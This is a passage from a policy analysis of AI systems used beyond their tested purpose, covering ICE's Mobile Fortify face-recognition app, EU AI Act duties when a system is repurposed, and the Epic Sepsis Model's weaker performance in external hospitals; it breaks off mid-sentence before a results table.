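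This is a significant modification under M-25-21's definition. The context changed from a checkpoint to a street, the scope grew from travellers to anyone an officer meets, and the purpose grew from confirming a person's identity to finding out who they are. Tests of the border system would therefore be misleading evidence about the app.

### Why street searches produce more errors

The first technical difference is how the photograph is taken. CBP's border trial used cameras at several heights and extra lighting after dark. Software checked whether each image was good enough to match, and had to handle hats, sunglasses, umbrellas and different walking speeds. An officer in the street takes the photograph with a phone in whatever light there is, and the person may be turning away.

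The second is the size of the search. In a one-to-one check, software compares a face with a single photograph, such as the one in a passport. In a one-to-many search, it compares the face with every record in a database, and each comparison is another chance to confuse two people. The false-match rate is the probability that the software will wrongly declare photographs of two different people to be the same person. For a single search,

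expected false matches = database size × false-match rate per comparison

NIST tests one-to-many search separately in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. It measures how often a search returns a match for someone who is not in the database, and how often it fails to find someone who is. Applying the results to Mobile Fortify would require knowing the algorithm version, cut-off score, database size and photograph quality. ICE's inventory entry gives none of these, so the table below assumes false-match rates of one in a million and one in a billion.

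| Search | Records compared | Expected false matches at one in a million | Expected false matches at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller against a passport photo | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| Passenger against everyone booked on a flight | 300 | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 |
| Person in the street against 250 million records | 250,000,000 | 250 | 0.25 |
| Person in the street against 1.2 billion images | 1,200,000,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |

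The flight is an invented example. The 250 million figure comes from a DHS document about a related app for local police. The 1.2 billion figure, from Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), is the number of images in the databases that Mobile Fortify draws on, so a particular search may cover only some of them.

A false-match rate of one in a million would be excellent at a passport desk but useless in a search of 250 million records, where it would produce 250 wrong candidates. Even at one in a billion, about 22% of those searches would return at least one wrong candidate. The rate would have to be one in 25 billion for the expected number of false matches to fall to one per hundred searches.

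The calculation makes three assumptions that are not quite true: that every record shows a different person, that none of them is the person being scanned, and that all pairs of strangers are equally easy to confuse. Large databases contain many photographs of the same people, which reduces the number of different strangers a search can return. Relatives look alike, as do people of the same age, sex and ancestry, so false matches will be more common for some people than for others. Suppliers can also adjust scores to account for a large database, and the agency can raise the cut-off.

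A higher cut-off makes the software miss more people who are in the database, most often when the photograph is poor, because a bad picture lowers even the correct match's score. The two differences make each other worse, because the strict cut-off that a huge database needs is too strict for a blurred photograph taken at dusk.

A search of this kind can still work well for people whose photographs are in the database, because the right record will usually get the highest score. But if someone is not in the database, any name the app returns will be wrong. The reliability of a match therefore depends on who gets scanned, as it did with the detector in the first section.

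Officers use Mobile Fortify so often that even a low error rate would affect many people. 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (June 2026) reported an ICE official's statement at a conference that officers had used the app more than 200,000 times. If one use in a thousand produced a wrong identity, there would have been more than 200 wrong identities.

### Known errors and the department's defence

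The clearest documented error happened in Oregon in 2025. The 404 Media article *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes testimony in which a CBP official said the app had returned two different names for a woman detained in an immigration raid. Both were wrong. The mismatch showed that at least one name was a mistake, but an officer who stopped after the first scan would have had no sign of a problem.

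A single case cannot establish an error rate, but it does contradict ICE's statement to lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), organised by the privacy group EPIC, pointed out that ICE's statement also conflicts with the most recent known DHS policy, which bars officers from using a face-recognition identification as the "sole basis" for enforcement.

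More errors may have occurred than the public record shows. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR that ICE had detained people whom the technology had wrongly identified (*Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, 2026). Many other wrong matches would be hard to discover, since a person released after one may never learn what name the officer saw.

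DHS told NPR that its methods are constitutional and that ICE uses technology "while respecting civil liberties and privacy interests". In the inventory, ICE says that officers in the field often have little information and have to consult several separate systems, and that the app makes identification faster.

That benefit is real and can help the person being scanned. Ramm (2026), in *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies*, retells the account of a 23-year-old US citizen whom agents stopped in Chicago on his way home from the gym. He had no identification. The agents handcuffed him and photographed his face, apparently for a face-recognition search, and he later heard one of them say that he did have papers. If the app was responsible, it gave the right answer and may have shortened the stop, but the agents had already handcuffed him before they took the photograph.

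A fair assessment would compare the app with what officers did before, including the mistakes they made when they had only a radio and what the person told them. M-25-21 requires the impact assessment to include that comparison. The comparison might favor the app, but DHS had not finished the assessment when it published its inventory in January 2026.

### Mobile Fortify against the seven practices

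ICE listed the app in that inventory as deployed and high-impact. Eight months after the app became operational, ICE marked all the minimum practices as in progress.

The entry on testing states that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models, and refers readers to CBP's entry. The gap between provider and deployer appears again here, between two agencies in the same department. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* criticised DHS for scattering information about such systems across its agencies without explaining in one place how the parts work together. Under M-25-21, an agency without access to a model must test it in other ways, such as sending it queries and checking the results, so ICE has little excuse. It could have asked officers to photograph a few thousand volunteers outdoors, by day and by night, including people known to be missing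 from the databases. Counting the wrong names the app returned would have given a rough error rate for street use within weeks.

In the section on potential impacts, ICE wrote that it would identify the impacts during the impact assessment. OMB requires that assessment before deployment so that an official can weigh the likely harms and accept them in writing. ICE put the app on officers' phones before completing the assessment. The independent review was also unfinished.

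Monitoring protocols were still in development. Useful monitoring would compare the name the app returned with the identity officers later established, and would record every scan so that an error rate could be calculated. It should also detect when the app is used for a new purpose. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged to Congress in June 2026 that the department had used face recognition on protesters. Whether or not it is lawful, identifying a protester is a different purpose from checking whether someone is subject to removal, and counting scans alone would not reveal the change.

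Operator training was also in progress while officers were already using the app to make decisions. The most important thing for them to learn would be that a match is a lead to check, but ICE has described the result as definitive.

ICE had not yet established a fail-safe. The app already has the parts for one, since officers could use fingerprints to confirm or refute a face match before acting on it. But in the procedure DHS described, officers take fingerprints when the face search finds no match, so a person whom the app wrongly matches might never get the second check. Two easy improvements would be to take fingerprints after any face match that could lead to an arrest and to accept documents that contradict the app.

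The appeal process was also unfinished. An appeal that might take weeks is a poor remedy for someone already in handcuffs. To be timely, a human review would have to be done during the stop by someone who can see the original photographs and has the authority to release the person. Feedback, the last of the seven practices, was in progress too. The most useful feedback would come from people who were wrongly identified, but they can complain only if they know they were scanned.

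OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to document the practices, so DHS could argue that an unfinished list in January broke no deadline. That argument is plausible for systems that agencies were already using when OMB issued the memorandum. It is much weaker for an app that ICE deployed seven weeks later, because OMB requires the impact assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case".

The timing argument no longer applied after 3 April. DHS may have completed the work by then without publishing it, but 404 Media reported in June that ICE and CBP were still using the app, and the department did not update its public inventory until July. FedScoop's report on that update does not mention Mobile Fortify. So for at least three months, the public could not tell whether officers were using an assessed system or one they should have switched off. OMB can demand evidence of compliance, but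 M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using a noncompliant system.

### A version for local police

In September 2025 ICE approved a second app, the Task Force Module, for local police. Under the federal 287(g) program, ICE gives local officers certain immigration powers, and officers in the program's Task Force Model can make immigration arrests during their ordinary duties. 404 Media obtained the department's privacy analysis of the app through a records request. In it, ICE wrote that officers will not know a person's citizenship when they first meet them and may photograph US citizens.

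The app searches more than 250 million records but shows the officer less than Mobile Fortify does. It displays either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person under ICE's authority, or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. This restriction is sensible because it puts a second person between the match and the arrest, but it protects people only if the ICE employee who answers checks the match independently instead of just reading out the record the app found.

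Giving the system to local police would be another significant change of context, because they have different training and meet people for different reasons, such as traffic stops. M-25-21 covers AI that others use on behalf of a federal agency, so ICE could not reasonably disclaim responsibility for the local version. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union called the privacy analysis "embarrassingly cursory" and objected that police would be making immigration decisions without the training for them.

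Local officers may also face lawsuits if they rely too heavily on a match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a Kentucky case in which a detective allegedly used face recognition alone to identify a man as a cheque-fraud suspect. Police jailed the man, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. The case did not involve ICE or its apps, and immigration arrests may raise different legal questions.

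It is unclear how far the local version has spread. ICE's privacy analysis gives a launch date of 24 September 2025, which NPR took to suggest that police were already using the app. Ramm found no record that ICE had issued it to any particular agency, and no report of a scan by a local officer. But the number of agencies that might receive it has grown quickly, with participating agencies in the Task Force Model rising from 522 on 25 September 2025 to 2,067 on 1 December 2026.

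## The EU AI Act: who answers when the purpose changes

Unlike the White House Blueprint and OMB's memorandum, the EU's AI Act of 2024 binds private companies. A company that neglects its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed most of the duties described here until at least December 2027.

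The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, so a company that puts a system to a new use can change which rules apply and who has to follow them.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", in a particular setting and under particular conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the definition in full. The definition covers what the provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials, so an advertisement can widen a system's purpose. US medical device law has a similar concept called "intended use".

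Article 3(13), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The tired radiologist running the nodule finder first would be an example. A use that nobody could have predicted is neither intended use nor reasonably foreseeable misuse.

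An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be covered by existing product law, for instance as a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment before sale. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, credit and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of a listed use.

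The provider decides whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products. A use listed in Annex III can be exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. This is stricter than OMB's "principal basis" test. An employer that ranks applicants by their likely performance is profiling them, so it can't avoid the rules by saying the ranking only supports a recruiter's judgement.

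### What the provider must test and what it must evaluate

The Commission publishes the amended Act online, article by article. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for the system's whole life. The steps do not all cover the same uses:

| Step in Article 9 | Uses it covers |
|---|---|
| Identify and analyse known and foreseeable risks | Intended purpose |
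| Estimate and evaluate risks | Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Evaluate other risks that monitoring reveals | Any use that appears in the monitoring data |
| Test that the system performs consistently | Intended purpose |

The Act therefore ties testing to the intended purpose but extends the evaluation of risks beyond it. The Blueprint makes a similar division between demonstrating safety for the intended use and mitigating harm outside it. The argument that nobody can measure performance without first defining a task supports both divisions.

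The provider must test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Suppose the maker of the nodule finder requires 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of scans will fail to process. By the 3/n rule, it needs about 300 test scans without a failure. If all 300 scans show adults, the maker has met its threshold but has no evidence of how often the software fails on children's scans. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18, but only "in view of its intended purpose".

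The Act is less clear about what a provider must do after evaluating a foreseeable misuse. One paragraph requires measures against the risks identified in the first step, which covers only the intended purpose. Another requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks "identified and evaluated" in the whole process, which includes misuse. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports the broader duty. Under the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, providers should also mitigate risks from foreseeable misuse, though they do not have to give the system extra training to do so.

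Under the broader reading, the maker of the nodule finder would have to address radiologists running the software before reading the scan themselves. It could hide the software's marks until the radiologist has entered a first opinion. The maker would not have to retrain the software or show how well it works as a first reader, but it should test whether radiologists can bypass this restriction, because testing under Article 9 is also meant to identify the right safeguards.

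The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider makes that judgement first and the Act gives no figure, so the complaint that the Blueprint set no threshold also applies to the Act. Under the Act, though, an authority can later disagree and force the provider to take action.

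*Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* requires the instructions to warn of any known or foreseeable circumstance, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions must also state the accuracy the provider found in testing and, where appropriate, the system's performance for the particular groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. A hospital reading the nodule finder's manual should therefore be able to see that the figures come from adults.

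### What happens once the system is in use

Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions. They must also assign people with the competence and authority to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If a deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. A hospital that ran children's scans through software intended for adults would be ignoring the instructions and supplying data unsuited to the software's intended purpose.

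Deployers must monitor the system as well. If a deployer has reason to think that using it according to the instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority, and suspend use.

The literal wording of that duty does not cover a danger caused by ignoring the instructions. The hospital would have to stop anyway, since it should not have been scanning children with the software, but it might stop without warning anyone. Its duty to pass relevant data to the provider is loose, and it has no clear obligation to warn the authority unless a serious incident has occurred. The provider could go on selling the software to other hospitals that are about to make the same mistake.

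Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data from deployers or other sources throughout each system's lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. A provider could satisfy much of this by tracking accuracy, but it would be a mistake not to record who uses the system and for what, because monitoring is the only way for unforeseen uses to enter the risk evaluation under Article 9. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The guidance will include a template, which the July amendment made voluntary.

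A provider must also report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. The last matters most for a hiring tool, because a biased ranking can break discrimination law without physically hurting anyone. The definition does not depend on the intended purpose, so an incident during an unplanned use counts.

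Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It must report no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

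A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's summary of the rules and draft guidance, counts 24 hours without an answer as a failure to reach the provider. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report.

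Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the July changes marked, contains the rules for unsafe systems. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 79, an authority that suspects a system of presenting a risk evaluates it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. Article 82 lets the authority demand action when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

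Article 82 is especially useful when people use a system for something its maker did not plan. EU product law covers risks that arise under reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, as well as in a product's intended use. If hospitals were predictably using a provider's software on children, the provider could not defend itself by showing that the software had passed every test for adult scans.

### When a user becomes the provider

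If a deployer, distributor or anyone else changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, Article 25 makes them the provider and transfers the provider's duties to them. The same happens to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

The wording of Article 25 is puzzling because the Act defines the intended purpose as whatever the provider specifies, and a deployer can't change the provider's instructions. The article makes sense only if adopting a new use gives the system a new intended purpose. This is also the most sensible reading of "intended use" in the Blueprint, but under the Act it has legal consequences.

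The Act does not specify how established the new use has to be. An employer that orders its recruiters to rank every applicant with a chatbot has plainly adopted that use, but a recruiter who tries it once, against company policy, probably has not adopted it on the employer's behalf.

The applicant-ranking software from the first section is a harder case. It was already high-risk before the employer began using it to choose whom to lay off, so the rule about systems that become high-risk does not apply. The employer becomes the provider only if it has made a "substantial modification". The text of the Act in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines this as an unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Since nobody altered the software, the employer could argue that the system did not change.

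That argument should fail, because it would give a company more duties for repurposing a harmless system than for repurposing one that was already high-risk. Even if it succeeded, the employer would still be a deployer that had ignored the instructions.

When a new company becomes the provider, the original one stops being the provider of that specific system but must help its successor. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The July amendment spelled out these duties and made breaching them punishable by a fine. The duties help close the gap in knowledge between provider and deployer.

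However, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. This large exception is fair to a small firm that never wanted to be involved in hiring or medicine. But it also means that companies using a system for something its maker ruled out have the weakest claim to information, even though they need it most.

Article 25 also requires anyone who supplies an AI system or model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and access the provider needs. The exception does not mention this duty, so a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses may still have to negotiate an agreement. CERRE, a regulation think tank, warned in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that companies outside high-risk areas could be drawn into supporting their customers' compliance,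 and it wanted the EU to clarify how far such obligations extend.

### A general chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer feeds job applicants' CVs to a general chatbot and interviews only the people the chatbot ranks highest. This use is high-risk under the Act, but who has which duties depends on what the chatbot company has told its customers.

If the company has clearly ruled out using the chatbot for hiring, the retailer has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider. Before using it that way, the retailer would have to set up risk management and quality management, write technical documentation, test the system and register it in an EU database. It would assess its own compliance, because biometric systems are the only ones listed in Annex III that can currently require an outside assessor.

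The retailer could do some of this. It could take 1,000 old applications that its recruiters had already assessed and decide in advance how closely the chatbot must agree with the recruiters. It could then change the names and dates of birth to see whether the ranking changes, and run each application several times, since a chatbot may answer differently each time. But it could hardly document the data someone else used to train the model, and the chatbot company could refuse to cooperate under the exception in Article 25, so the retailer would do better to buy a product made for hiring.

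If the chatbot's intended purpose already includes hiring, the chatbot company is the provider. The company has to test how well the system ranks applicants, describe its accuracy and foreseeable misuse, monitor it and report incidents.

The retailer is a deployer in either case. It must provide competent human oversight and tell applicants that it is using the system. Before using the system on existing staff, it must also inform them and their representatives. According to the Austrian regulator RTR's *Deployer obligations*, a person can demand a clear explanation of a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The retailer would have to explain the chatbot's role and the main elements of the decision, so giving an applicant only their rank would not be enough.

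The company may also have said nothing about hiring. If that means hiring is outside the intended purpose, the retailer becomes the provider but can demand the company's help.

| | Company clearly excluded hiring | Company was silent, and silence does not include hiring | Intended purpose includes hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the hiring system | Retailer | Retailer | Chatbot company |
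| Testing and documentation | Retailer, without a right to the original provider's help | Retailer, with the chatbot company's help | Chatbot company |
| Reporting serious incidents | Retailer | Retailer | Chatbot company, once it learns of them |
| Oversight and notice to applicants | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
| Who supervises the provider | National authority | National authority | AI Office, if the company also made the underlying model |

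The July amendment gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, exclusive power over most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. National authorities still supervise deployers outside that provider's group. A national authority that suspects the chatbot company of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to investigate, but may wait up to four months to learn whether it will.

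### The Commission's draft answer

On 19 May 2026 the Commission published its draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. In paragraph 12, the Commission took the position that if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", particularly when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Under this interpretation, the middle column of the table no longer applies, and a chatbot company that advertises an assistant for any office task becomes the provider of a hiring system.

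A company's terms of service might ban using its chatbot for hiring decisions while its website shows a manager sorting CVs with it. The Commission considers such a ban insufficient if the company's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promotes the use. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

A chatbot company can reasonably object that its product is general, so an accurate description will sound like "broadly applicable". If every use it fails to exclude becomes an intended purpose, it must set test thresholds for hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and much else, including uses that no customer has adopted. The company's safest response is to exclude all of Annex III in every document. Retailers would then become providers without any right to the company's help, although they are worse placed to test the model.

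But the company controls how it describes its product and earns money from the uses it encourages. If it wants employers as customers, it can sell a hiring product and test it. Otherwise, it can clearly rule out hiring and stop advertising that use. Without paragraph 12, a company could sell subscriptions to recruiters and use a disclaimer that few of them will read to pass all the legal responsibility to them.

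The Commission's position on disclaimers is well supported, because Article 3(12) counts promotional materials as evidence of the intended purpose. Its treatment of silence is more doubtful, because the definition refers to a use that the provider has "specified", and a provider that never mentions hiring has not specified it. The Commission also blurs the distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse by giving weight to whether a use is foreseeable. Two paragraphs earlier, it explained that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

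The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Commission had adopted them. In May, the Commission was also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which do not appear to have been published either. The amended Act requires guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. Those would be the right place to settle how firmly a deployer must adopt a new use before the deployer becomes the provider, and whether a new use alone can be a substantial modification.

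### Missing standards and later deadlines

The Act leaves the details of testing to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity". This means authorities treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. A provider may choose another method but must justify it.

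The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its procedures and responsibilities. The rest were still in development. A maker of hiring software could use the published standard to organise its testing department, but the standard does not specify how many CVs to test or what error rate to accept.

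Even a complete set would be of limited help with unplanned uses, because a company can't choose suitable metrics until somebody has defined the new purpose.

The missing standards were one reason for the postponement in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Another was that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will apply the Act. The rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

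According to the Official Journal, the Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the date the EU adopted the amendment, but the Journal is the authoritative record.

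Until December 2027, the retailer can therefore rank applicants with a chatbot without following the high-risk rules, although data protection and discrimination law already apply. The Act's rules on monitoring and incident reports have applied since August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems, so they will have little effect until the rules defining that category start to apply.

Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Because the exemption depends on design, a change of purpose alone may not end it. An employer that starts using an old hiring tool to select people for redundancy in 2028 could argue that the design is the same and the tool is still exempt.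 The argument is weaker for a general chatbot that becomes high-risk only when someone repurposes it.

### General-purpose models, a new ban and AI agents

A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against, so the Act bases its duties on what the model can do. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce large-scale risks. For example, they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, whatever its maker intended.

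These providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a guide to compliance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one of the Code's commitments, which requires a provider to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for these models.

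This kind of assessment will not show whether the chatbot ranks job applicants fairly. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates the companies that provide a model from those that fine-tune it, build it into a product or deploy it. Someone in the second group still has to test the particular use.

The July amendment also added a ban that addresses misuse more directly than anything in Article 9. Since 2 December 2026, no one may put on the EU market an AI system intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the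 provider must be able to correct misuse that it observes or others report.

For this one kind of misuse, a provider must therefore have safeguards in place before release, whether or not its system is high-risk. Under the preamble to the amendment, safeguards such as refusal training and output filters should "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the output, which in practice means testing them against people who try to bypass them. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. Legislators could write such a strict rule because they could name the harm in advance, which they cannot do for most unplanned uses.

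The Act can fairly be criticised for only indirectly addressing the misuse of AI agents, which carry out a task by choosing and taking a series of steps. Apart from a few general duties, it covers an agent's misuse only if the agent is a high-risk system, the agent runs on a regulated model, or the use is banned. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that assessment bodies use to describe their expertise.

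Suppose a company buys an agent to book travel and answer email, and a manager tells it to find out who on the team is falling behind. The agent reads everyone's messages and ranks the team. Evaluating workers is a high-risk use, but the provider did not offer it and the company never decided to adopt it. A single instruction changed the agent's purpose, and the only record of that might be the manager's chat history.

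Some existing duties fit agents fairly well. Foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, and providers must analyse such interaction in their monitoring where relevant. But these duties apply to high-risk systems, and the provider of a travel-booking agent may not have classified it as high-risk. The deployer's duties also don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities, so if someone uses an agent to track a former partner, the victim has to rely on other laws.

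The provider could voluntarily close part of this gap by programming the agent to stop when an instruction would lead to a high-risk use, such as ranking employees, and to log the attempt. This would also be better evidence that the provider had really excluded such uses than a line in the terms of service.

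## A hospital sepsis alarm used where it had not been tested

A system can be used in settings where it was not tested, even if its purpose stays the same. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the White House cited in its Blueprint, warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals used it for that purpose, but their patients, record-keeping and treatment habits differed from those of the hospitals where Epic Systems had developed it.

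Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. One in three patients who die in a hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague and doctors often can't be sure of the diagnosis until later, so a reliable early alarm would be valuable.

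Epic makes electronic health record software, so its model can draw on data that hospitals already collect. The first version, released in 2018, gives each item in a patient's record a fixed weight and combines the weighted items into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses a cut-off, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

### The test at Michigan

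*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

They first measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

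The AUC summarises every possible cut-off, but a hospital has to use a particular one. At a cut-off of 6, the results were as follows, with some of the counts worked out by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other two-thirds. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

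Doctors had already spotted many of the 843 patients the model flagged, so the benefit was smaller still. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, which means one patient might have gained from the alarm for every 38 who set it off.

### A different hospital or a different definition?

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and attributed the difference in results to how each side defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

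So some of the drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 comes from measuring a different outcome, and the study alone can't show how much comes from moving the model to Michigan. Epic had in effect tested whether the model could predict that a doctor would treat a patient for sepsis, while hospitals wanted to find patients whose sepsis no doctor had noticed. A product description would use the same words for both tasks.

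Studies that apply one definition of sepsis in several hospitals give clearer evidence of how the setting affects the model's performance. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the original model at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, although the weights and the definition of sepsis were the same everywhere. A hospital therefore can't rely on a test done elsewhere, even if that test was honest and recent.

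The problem extends to Epic's other prediction tools, such as those for unplanned readmissions and missed appointments. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that they performed worse, and much more variably, in real-world studies than in Epic's own figures.

### Alarms that come after the doctor has acted

A sepsis alarm is of little use once treatment has begun. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a study that looked only at scores from before treatment. In that study, the original model could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for this result. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is slightly worse than a coin toss.

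The likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them, the score could go up, and a test that included those later scores would count the doctor's suspicion as the model's prediction. A hospital can avoid this mistake by using only scores recorded before the first sign that a clinician was worried, such as an order for a blood culture.

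### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of fixed weights, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits and stays at the same four health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own records. They set each site's cut-off so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

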